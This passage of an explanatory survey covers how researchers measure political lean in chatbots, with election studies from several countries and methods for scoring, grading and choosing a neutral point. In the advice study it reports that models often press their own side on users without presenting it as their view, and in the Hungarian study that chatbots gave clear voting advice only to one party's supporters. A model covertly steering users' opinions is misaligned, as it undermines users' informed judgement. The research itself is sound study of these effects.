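Comparing the models with voters gives a better idea of their political direction. For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues found matching yes-or-no questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers record their political views. They scored each group of voters by the share in favour minus the share against, from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), and scored the models' texts the same way. On average, the models were about 0.3 points from Democrats and about 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, the models' texts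 scored about −0.5, more opposed than either party. Democrats on the site were almost evenly split (−0.04). Twenty issues are too few to represent American politics, and volunteers on a website aren't a random sample of voters, but the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 is large.

A model's default stance also affects its answers when the prompt specifies a side. When asked for positive texts, GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive ones on 167 issues, and when asked for negative texts, it wrote mainly negative ones on 197, though it often added a caveat from the other side. The more often it wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (correlation −0.65). A user who asks for an attack on a policy the model tends to favour will get one, but it will probably be softer than an attack on something else. A later version of *IssueBench* covers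 ten models and again finds these biases common and persistent.

### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), led by a team at Chalmers University of Technology, adapted the method to Sweden's general election of September 13, 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish, again in neutral, positive and negative versions. This made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or about 148,000 texts. They collected the texts between July 30 and August 12 and used an LLM grader with the same six categories. Two people were due to check a sample of 540 labels by hand, but hadn't finished when the study appeared.

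The models differed considerably in how often their texts were one-sided. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. Claude, Gemini and Mistral fell in between. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. Only 0.9% of all texts were outright refusals.

The six chatbots supported everything from a wealth tax to lower taxes, probably because of how the prompts were worded. One of the study's "neutral" prompts asks for "an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro", which is already a request for the case in favour. A one-sided essay for the euro therefore mostly shows that the model followed instructions, and GPT's neutral texts are better described as hedging than as an absence of lean. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the models other than Grok averaged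 +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although hardly any Swedish voter holds both positions.

Differences between models are more informative, because all six had the same wording. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
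| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Since Grok wrote one-sided texts in favour of so many proposals, some of its high scores may reflect that habit rather than politics. The third legal gender is the clearest evidence of a political lean, because Grok opposed it even though the prompt's wording pushed towards support. Across all 107 proposals, Grok's scores also had the lowest correlation with those of the other models, which a general tendency to agree would not produce by itself. The lean to the right on these subjects therefore looks real, although the size of the gaps is uncertain.

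The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, were nearest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. For Grok, the centre-right Moderates were almost as close. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presented this as a sign of moderation, but the evidence for that is thin. The study coded every party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never at zero, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual distances to the nearest party were 1.45 to 1.52, so the models weren't close to any party, including the Social Democrats. One would expect this of neutral texts, but also of a model that supports both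 left-wing and right-wing proposals.

Some researchers use role-play to get models to commit to a position more firmly than they would in an essay. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 stories, each with four stages of rising pressure. In one story, the model plays a parent whose daughter captains a sports team, thinks the rules on transgender athletes are unfair, and is afraid to speak up. Commitment to a position scored 3.08 on a five-point scale for direct questions and 4.47 during the stories. Seven of the eight models came out left of centre, while Grok's results varied too much to place it. But rewording a story changed the scores more in the later stages than in the early ones. Role-play also makes the test somewhat less realistic, since few users ask a chatbot to play a parent.

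### Advice to someone who is already leaning

When a chatbot gives advice, the user's opinion and the chatbot's own lean can both affect the reply. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, designed an experiment to separate these two effects. They gave six models 220 questions, each with two opposing answers. Fifty were about public policy, and the others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose an answer six times per question and treated its most common choice as the model's own side. Then, in fresh conversations, a user mentioned the question, leaned towards one answer or the other, and added "Help me think this through".

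Two LLM graders scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive numbers for replies that favoured the model's own side. From each pair of replies the researchers calculated two quantities:

own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when the user disagrees) / 2

ask influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when the user disagrees) / 2

Suppose a model's own side is against cancelling student debt. If it firmly tells both users that cancellation is a bad idea, the scores are +4 and +4, so own influence is 4 and ask influence is 0. If it tells each user that they are right, the scores are +4 and −4, so own influence is 0 and ask influence is 4. If it gives both users an even-handed review, both quantities are 0. Own influence measures how far the model pulls towards its own side, but not whether that side is on the left or the right.

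For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to argue for a stated side. All six argued for either answer at nearly full strength, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no trace of their own side. Pradhan and colleagues point out that companies test their chatbots' balance with requests much like these. Such tests missed the differences that appeared when a user wanted help with thinking. The results for the policy questions were:

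| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly agreed with the user, while Sonnet and Muse mostly declined to reach a verdict. Only Grok's replies leaned strongly towards the model's own side. On student debt, all six of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that the user had to make the decision personally, replies overall followed the user's view somewhat less, but leaned towards the model's own side about as much as before.

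The study calls much of this steering covert. Across all five subjects, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model's side, compared with 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never presented a view as its own.

For the 85% figure, the researchers counted a reply as disclosing a view only if the model presented the view as its own. Grok's blunt "No" on student debt therefore counts as undisclosed, though its disagreement is obvious. The figure also combines critical replies from all subjects, and the models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy. In one dilemma, an executive can secretly read a competitor's confidential plans, and most people would want a chatbot to criticise a user who leans towards doing so. The figures show that models often press a side without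 calling it theirs, but they don't show political steering on that scale.

For the three models whose weights are public, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model's own side matched the user's. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user almost completely, yet the probe could identify Ministral's own side 88% of the time, against 53% for a baseline. Pushing the internal activity away from the model's own side reversed the advice in two of the three models, while a random push of the same strength didn't. The same push changed almost nothing when a model was arguing for an assigned side. The choice a model makes when forced therefore corresponds to something present during ordinary advice, which supports the view that forcing uncovers a tendency. How much that tendency affects what users read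 depends on the model and the request. Pradhan and colleagues concede that the probe may partly pick up something broader, such as the model's general assistant manner.

### Which party to vote for

In a survey of more than 1,000 Dutch citizens, 77% thought it unlikely that they would ask a chatbot how to vote, and 13% weren't sure (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025, *Don't ask AI for election advice*). The remaining one in ten or so is still a lot of voters. Voting advice is also easier to score than most advice because the answers end in the name of a party.

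Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, around the Danish general election of 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen, the study had two parts. In the first, the models responded to political statements from Danish candidate tests, and all of them came out in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. In the second, the researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first for any voter.

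A simple pull to the left doesn't explain that pattern. The Red–Green Alliance is on the far left, but the Moderates are centrist and Liberal Alliance is a right-wing party that wants lower taxes and a smaller state. The parties that some models ignored are all on the right, so the right lost out on balance despite Liberal Alliance's gain. The parties the models recommended most weren't the ones closest to the models' own answers.

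In Germany the error went the other way. Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked which party each should vote for. The study compared the answers with a standard formula that picks the party with the closest positions, giving more weight to the issues a respondent cares about. Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, both economically left-wing. Even so, following Gemini's advice would have led most respondents to a party closer to their views. The gain was largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education.

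A study in Japan found a third pattern. During the last week of the February 2026 election campaign, Miyazaki and Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to advise invented voters of different sexes, regions and policy views, and collected 36,300 answers. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, although the ballot had eleven parties. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), this happened because of which sources the models could access. The same could happen elsewhere. If a chatbot finds plenty about one party's programme and little about its rivals', its recommendations will be skewed even if it has no tendency to favour that party's policies.

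Given these studies, it is risky to predict a chatbot's voting advice from its score on a political quiz. Models that usually score left of centre recommended the AfD to too many Germans and Liberal Alliance to too many Danes.

### Leaning without stating a view

Many chatbots now avoid recommending a party. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that they mostly did so in a recent study, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. Advice that recommends no party can still fail to be neutral in several ways.

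The first is through the choice of arguments. When Claude Sonnet 5 was forced to choose whether a small software team should make a habit of programming in pairs, it answered "no". It urged a user who was in favour to "pressure-test this before you commit", asked what problem they were trying to solve, and described the research as mixed. With a user who was against, it began with the strongest case against pair programming. Sonnet did not state any disagreement in either reply, but the graders scored both as leaning clearly towards its own side, at +2.5 and +2.0.

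The evidence for this is much weaker on public policy. Sonnet and Muse reached no verdict equally often, but Sonnet's own influence was 0.31 and Muse's was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, yet almost none of this showed in its advice. Sonnet took a strong position on only 4%. Its small influence was statistically detectable, but could have come entirely from the 11% of its replies that reached a verdict. If those replies favoured its own side by three points on average and the rest were balanced, the overall figure would be 0.33.

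A chatbot can also mention some parties more than others while declining to choose between them. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (2026) counted the parties, politicians and issues mentioned in answers to neutral questions about the European and American elections of 2024. The language models were cautious and often refused to answer, but the answers they gave still showed ideological preferences, which varied with the model, the language and the wording. The study had only 205 answers from language models, too few to conclude much about any one model. Frequent mention also doesn't necessarily mean support, since a party in government will come up more often in any accurate account.

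The clearest case comes from Hungary, where the chatbots' caution varied with the user's political beliefs. Before the 2026 election, the rights organisation Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, one to match each party on the ballot, and tested each set ten times on ChatGPT and Gemini with each of two kinds of question. Liberties found that the chatbots gave clear voting advice only when the beliefs matched Fidesz, the ruling party. Users whose views matched Tisza, its main challenger, might be pointed to parties too small to enter parliament. An average refusal rate would have missed this lean, since each vague answer looks like ordinary caution on its own.

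## Scoring which side an answer favours

A direction score is a number that shows which side an answer favours. Researchers can calculate it from the chosen options on a multiple-choice quiz, but a person or program has to read and judge open answers first. In both cases, someone has to decide which side each position belongs to.

### Keying and averaging

Agreeing that "The rich are too highly taxed" is a right-wing answer, and agreeing that "The minimum wage should go up" is a left-wing one. Researchers therefore give each item a key, +1 if agreement favours the right and −1 if it favours the left. They also give each option a number, for example +2 for "strongly agree", +1 for "agree", 0 for a neutral option, −1 for "disagree" and −2 for "strongly disagree". The direction score is the average of the products:

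direction score = Σ over items (key × answer) / number of items

A chatbot scores (+1) × (−1) = −1 for disagreeing with the first statement and (−1) × (+1) = −1 for agreeing with the second, so both left-wing answers get the same sign. Törnberg and Schimmel scored the Political Compass Test this way. Their six models averaged between −1.23 and −0.42 when the user gave no introduction.

The website doesn't publish its keys, so researchers usually assign their own. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), human annotators and three language models assigned keys separately. Their agreement was 0.726, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The three models disagreed on only 5 of 120 decisions, but this is only weak evidence that the keys are sound, because the same models also took the test.

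Politicians' answers can supply the scoring keys instead. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* took the answers of 184 Swiss members of parliament to 67 questions, used a statistical method to find the single line along which the members differed most, and then placed the chatbots on that line. Nobody has to judge whether a question is left-wing or right-wing, but the line describes only Swiss politics.

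A plain average also counts every item equally. Agreeing to a slightly higher minimum wage moves the score as much as agreeing to abolish private property, which far fewer people would accept. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, a method also used in exam scoring, to account for how difficult each item is to agree with.

### Catching a habit of agreeing

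A chatbot that tends to agree with statements, as some people do in surveys, can appear ideological if agreement favours the same side on most items. Reverse-keyed items, where agreement favours the other side, can separate this tendency from ideology.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a real tendency, a habit and some noise. With 0 as the midpoint of the scale, their model becomes:

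answer = key × direction + habit + noise

Multiplying by the key and averaging over the items gives:

direction score = direction + habit × (share of right-keyed items − share of left-keyed items)

If a quiz has equal numbers of right-keyed and left-keyed items, a chatbot's habit of agreeing cancels out. Researchers can also estimate the chatbot's direction and its habit of agreeing separately. Suppose its answers average +1.2 on right-keyed items and +0.4 on left-keyed ones. Its direction is half the difference, +0.4, and its habit of agreeing is half the sum, +0.8. A quiz with only right-keyed items would have scored its direction at +1.2, three times as far to the right.

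Törnberg and Schimmel coded 36 of the Political Compass Test's propositions as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and 6 as non-political. A respondent with no political views who agreed with every proposition would therefore score (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26, which is right of centre. They argue that this makes the models' left-leaning scores more convincing, since a habit of agreeing would have pushed the scores to the right.

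Some models may have a habit of disagreeing, which would push the other way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no format produced 31 to 203% more answers equivalent to "no". Four of the five models also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed, so they favoured the word itself rather than disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

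A habit of disagreeing can't explain most of the left-leaning scores. Answering "disagree" to every question on the Political Compass Test would give −0.26, and answering "strongly disagree" to every question would give −0.52. Five of the six models scored −1.10 or lower. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, scored −0.42, which a habit of strongly disagreeing could explain.

Answering habits can matter much more in other tests. Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. On the personality questionnaire, these habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The commercial models were less prone to this than the open ones, and the study didn't test political questions, so the percentages may not carry over. But a political quiz can't detect the problem without reverse-keyed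 items.

### Two chatbots with the same average

Suppose researchers ask two chatbots ten contested value questions and score each answer from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). Chatbot A scores 0 on every question. Chatbot B scores −2 on five, including those on abortion and the carbon tax, and +2 on the other five, including those on immigration and gun control.

| | First five questions | Other five questions | Direction score | Average distance from 0 |
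|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot B | −2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

Both chatbots have the same direction score, but they would be very different to use. Anyone who asks B about abortion gets a firm left-wing answer, and five right-wing answers on other subjects don't balance it for that user. The last column averages the answers' scores after removing their signs, and it differs between the two chatbots. It can't show which way a chatbot leans, so researchers need both numbers, and preferably the score for each question as well.

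Whether B is biased depends on what "biased" means. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) follows political scientists who define an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas. By that definition, a model that argues for both sides of the spectrum has no political bias, so a score of 0 for B is correct. The definition suits someone who wants to know whether a chatbot has an ideology, but it is little help in judging whether the chatbot will give a fair answer about abortion.

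A's zeros are ambiguous too, since they could be two-sided answers or refusals, and they depend on what the scale treats as neutral.

### Asking human readers

For open answers, the most direct method is to ask people which way a text leans. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. This produced 180,126 judgments from head-to-head comparisons, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

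*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study because Democrats had the least reason to notice a slant towards their own side. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest.

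One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that life is always valuable, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw that answer as left-leaning. Google's Gemini gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers saw its answer as neutral. They saw the answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

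In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round with models available by late summer 2025. Gemini was the only major model that didn't score noticeably left, and Grok scored furthest left. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models shown. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had judged unslanted.

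The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. Readers, especially Republicans, then saw less left-wing slant in the answers. Readers were also more inclined to trust them. The new answers used more words that signal hedging, such as "complex", "careful" and "sides", so part of the improvement may come from a more cautious tone rather than a fairer choice of arguments, and readers' ratings alone can't separate the two.

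Perceived slant can also differ from actual slant. If one party rejects a well-established fact, its voters may see an accurate answer as biased. The study reduced this problem by choosing questions that are mainly about values, but the method would be much riskier for questions about vaccines or election fraud. In 2025 Hall considered surveys of this size too expensive to repeat regularly.

### Counting phrases and combining measures

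Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* combines four measures, the first of which uses a computer to compare a chatbot's wording with that of politicians. From speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022, Rozado extracted the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished each party from the other. Democrats favoured "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans favoured "southern border" and "government spending".

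Rozado then had 20 chatbots write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. The phrase score is:

phrase score = distance from Democrats' phrase frequencies − distance from Republicans' phrase frequencies

The distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows the more they differ. All 20 chatbots had negative scores, which means their wording was closer to the Democrats'. As a check, Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The outlets' scores correlated strongly (0.80) with bias ratings from AllSides, a media-rating company.

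That check shows that the method can put texts in roughly the right order from left to right, but not that zero is in the right place. One of Rozado's results suggests that it isn't. RightwingGPT, an experimental model trained to lean right, favoured Republican phrases only slightly, while its left-wing counterpart heavily favoured Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a chatbot with no lean would score left of zero.

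The other three measures are less unusual. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It also rated each comment on a public figure as negative, neutral or positive, so that Rozado could compare the treatment of left-wing and right-wing figures. For the last measure, each chatbot took each of three political quizzes ten times. All four measures put the chatbots left of centre on average.

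Rozado combined the four measures by converting each model's results to z-scores (the result minus the average for all models, divided by the standard deviation) and averaging them. This puts phrase counts and quiz scores on a common scale, but it also removes any lean the models share. If every chatbot were far to the left, the least left-leaning would still score to the right of zero. The combined index can therefore rank chatbots, but only the separate measures can show whether they lean left.

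The ranking looks fragile. Google's small Gemma 1.1 model ranked as the least biased of the 20, while a larger version of the same model ranked 16th. Grok was the second least biased and two Gemini models were the most biased. The human readers put the same companies in nearly the opposite order, with Google's models the least slanted and xAI's Grok among the most. The studies may have tested different versions of the models. But Rozado also concedes that a different mix of methods might give a different ranking, and there is no obvious reason why wording, policy advice, praise of politicians and quiz answers should each make up a quarter of the score.

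### Stance classifiers

A stance classifier is a program trained to decide whether a text agrees or disagrees with a given statement. Faulborn and colleagues used one to score 11 models' answers to 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Each statement also appeared in a reworded version and in a version expressing the opposite political view. Asking each version in ten ways, three times each, produced 88,110 answers, nearly all in the models' own words.

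For each side's statements, the researchers calculated:

bias = (answers that agree − answers that disagree) / (all answers that agree, disagree or are neutral)

total = (bias for right-wing statements − bias for left-wing statements) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its bias is +0.4 on the left-wing statements and −0.2 on the right-wing ones, so the total is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. Because the formula averages each side separately, a habit of agreeing cancels out even when one side has more statements, unlike in the plain average.

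No model scored clearly on the right, and the chatbots were further left than the raw models. GPT-4 was close to the centre, and the most slanted models reached only the middle of the left-wing quarter of the chart. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the Political Compass Test than on the academic survey. The models ranked similarly but not identically on the two sets of statements, with rank correlations of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones.

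An existing classifier performed poorly, so the researchers trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. They then tested it on 264 more, labelled by two people, and kept only the answers where it was at least 90% confident, which excluded about a third of the data. On the remaining answers, its accuracy score (an average that gives each label equal weight) was 0.93 out of 1. Hedged answers are probably harder to classify than blunt ones, so excluding the low-confidence answers may make the models look more opinionated than they were.

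### Checking graders against people

Most recent studies use an LLM grader, which needs no special training and can follow detailed criteria. Researchers usually check the grader by having people score a sample of the same answers and seeing how closely the scores match. Agreement depends partly on the task. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the grader matched people almost perfectly, but its task was easy because the models had been told to take a clear stance.

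*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared its three LLM graders with human raters on answers from the condition where the graders had agreed least. Three volunteers placed 100 of these answers on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average human score and the average LLM score had a correlation of 0.626, which is high enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers but too low to trust the score of any single answer.

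A correlation also can't reveal a constant error. If a grader put every answer one point further left than people did, the correlation would be 1, and every chatbot would look more left-wing than it was. This matters because the grader is a language model and may share the lean it is supposed to measure. Researchers should therefore report the average difference between the grader's scores and human scores along with the correlation.

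Hall raises a similar objection to graders in *AI's Political Architecture*, where he reports that language models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the American public. He also argues that companies shouldn't grade their products with their own models, since people are unlikely to trust the result even if it is accurate.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models treat different countries in international conflicts, has some of the more thorough checks on its grading. The main grader was a Claude model, and the study tested no Anthropic models, so the grader never scored its own family. A second model also graded the answers. The researchers hid the countries' names from both graders for some answers, which changed the scores only slightly. Two people then scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the graders' verdicts, and agreed reasonably well with the main grader. Hiding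 names would be just as useful in domestic politics, where a grader might react to the word "Republican" instead of the argument.

Human scores are also an imperfect standard. Three people rated 200 open answers for *Framing the Narrative* (2026), and one of them seems to have marked every hedged answer as neutral. Another rater might score the same answer as leaning slightly to one side because of the arguments it includes. Annotators need instructions in advance on how to score hedged answers, or differences in how they treat hedging will look like political disagreement.

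### Where a single left–right axis fails

Every method so far relies on a key that marks which position is left and which is right, and those labels can change. For decades, free trade was a mainstream Republican position, and many trade unions on the left wanted protection from imports. Then Donald Trump made tariffs a central Republican policy. A chatbot that strongly supports tariffs could score +2 under a key based on today's Republican leadership and −2 under one based on the older union position. On a ten-question quiz, changing the key for that one question would move the chatbot's direction score by 0.4.

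Researchers can avoid choosing a scoring key by comparing the chatbot's answers with those of each party's voters. Törnberg and Schimmel did this with 1,540 survey questions. The models they tested were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all questions, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. Both ranges are correct, but the second gives a much stronger impression of a lean. On questions where the parties barely differ, being slightly closer to one means very little.

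The comparison also gives odd results when one party is divided, as Democratic voters are about transgender athletes. Suppose 90% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats support a restriction. A chatbot that supports it in half its answers and opposes it in the other half would match the Democrats exactly and be 40 points from the Republicans. The method would count the chatbot as Democratic, although it had taken neither side overall.

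Free speech is hard to score because each side defends some speech and wants limits on other speech. Someone on the left may want stricter rules on racist posts and fewer on protests, and someone on the right may want the reverse. *Think Again!* (2025) scored ten models by topic on a scale from −1 to 1. On free speech against social harmony, all ten were within 0.16 of zero. On LGBTQ+ inclusion, they scored between 0.65 and 0.91 in favour. Because each score is an average over the whole topic, the free-speech scores could come from even-handed answers, like chatbot A's, or from strong opinions that cancel out, like chatbot B's.

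Separate economic and cultural axes help with some of these problems, and Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that one axis isn't enough. But a second axis doesn't settle whether support for tariffs is left or right. For questions like that, reporting the chatbot's position, such as "favours tariffs", is more informative than labelling it left or right.

Wording creates a different problem, because it often makes one side sound more appealing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the Political Compass Test that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect society's support. It also agreed with one from the World Values Survey that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses on the same topic. Agreement with the two statements is scored in opposite directions, but many people would agree with both, since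 each describes something attractive and leaves out the drawbacks.

Asking for the opposite view as well only partly solves this. One of the study's statements praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Its rewritten opposite calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Hardly anyone would reject that, so agreeing with it is weak evidence of where a chatbot stands between the main parties.

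Slogans also affect phrase counts. The 2010 newspaper study that inspired Rozado's method found that left-leaning outlets tended to write "estate tax" and right-leaning ones "death tax". "Estate tax" is the legal name, so a chatbot that used it would look slightly more left-wing, whatever it wrote about the tax.

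## What counts as neutral

A direction score measures how far an answer lies from a zero point that somebody has to choose. Rozado's phrase counts showed how easily that point can be misplaced. It could be set in at least five ways: by the midpoint of a questionnaire, public opinion, the middle of the parties' positions, the evidence, or refusal to take sides. The same answers can lean left when measured from one of these points and right when measured from another.

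### The midpoint of a questionnaire

On most political quizzes, zero is the score at which left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out, so the position it represents depends on which statements the quiz contains. A chatbot that consistently recommends a minimum wage of $15 would agree that the minimum wage should be at least $10, which counts as a left-wing answer, but disagree that it should be at least $20, which counts as a right-wing answer. The same chatbot could therefore score as left-wing or right-wing depending on which statement the quiz used.

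Using equal numbers of left-keyed and right-keyed items cancels out a tendency to agree with statements, but it doesn't guarantee that the midpoint of the scale is neutral. If the left-wing statements are mild and the right-wing ones extreme, a moderate person will accept all the left-wing statements, reject all the right-wing ones, and score left on every item. Item response theory can adjust for how extreme the statements are, but its zero point is usually the average of the people who took the test, which makes that zero a measure of public opinion.

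Even if a questionnaire's midpoint isn't neutral, it is still useful for comparing two chatbots, or one chatbot at two dates, because the error shifts both scores by about the same amount.

### Public opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with real survey respondents instead of a quiz's midpoint. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date, with the public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups. For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each option, set refusals aside, and calculated:

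alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (number of options − 1)]

The 1-Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that one set of answers must move to match the other. An alignment of 1 means that the model's answers are spread over the options exactly as people's are.

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Human feedback also changed which groups the OpenAI models matched best. The raw model, davinci, scored 0.774 for its match with liberals and 0.772 for its match with very conservative people. Its trained successor, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 and 0.661. Training therefore weakened the match with both groups, by about twice as much for very conservative people.

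The drop came partly from overconfidence, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. The alignment score penalises this whichever option the model favours. Suppose a question has four options, and half the public picks option 1 while the other half picks option 4. A model that always picks option 1 is on average 1.5 steps from the public, so its alignment is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. A model that always picks option 2 also scores 0.5. Only a model that picks option 1 half the time and option 4 half the time gets a perfect score of 1.

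In this case the score doesn't distinguish an extreme model from a moderate one, and a chatbot that gives every user a strong opinion at random would score perfectly. That would be a strange definition of neutrality, and Santurkar and colleagues didn't propose it as one. They warn that matching US opinion exactly may not be desirable, and describe the dataset as a probe for finding whose views a model fails to reflect. For example, every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over.

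Comparing a chatbot with the average opinion avoids the problem of random strong opinions, but it hides disagreement. In the same example, the average is 2.5, a position that nobody holds.

Later work on newer models, including *IssueBench* and the surveys by Aldahoul and colleagues, has mostly confirmed the direction of the lean. Findings on how easily a prompt changes the lean have varied more. Santurkar and colleagues got only modest improvements when they told a model to answer as a member of a particular group, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel reversed the lean of most of the models they tested with one sentence about the user. The two studies used different measures, so the models may have changed less than these results suggest.

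### The same answers in two countries

A comparison with public opinion also depends on whose opinion is used. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international survey projects. They tested one early Anthropic model, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

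One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The table shows how far a hypothetical chatbot that picks the economy 60% of the time would be from public opinion in three countries, and how far the Anthropic model was. Positive numbers mean the model favours the economy more than the public does.

| Country | People who chose the economy | Imagined chatbot (60%) | Anthropic model (1.35%) |
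|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | +19 points | −40 points |
| Turkey | 48.7% | +11 points | −47 points |
| Russia | 83.1% | −23 points | −82 points |

The imagined chatbot leans towards the economy relative to people in the United States and towards democracy relative to people in Russia, although its answers are identical. The Anthropic model leans towards democracy relative to people in all three countries, so the choice of country changes only the size of its lean. A finding that holds across countries is much safer to report than one that depends on a single population.

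A company could try to give each country its own zero point, but Durmus and colleagues found this hard to do with prompts. Translating the questions into Russian didn't make the model's answers most like those of Russians. Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer did make them most like Russians' answers, but it also produced caricatures. With that prompt, the model called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, while only about 31% of actual Russians do.

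Even within one country, opinion changes, and a majority can be wrong or unjust. A chatbot that matched American opinion in the 1950s would have opposed interracial marriage.

### The middle of the party positions

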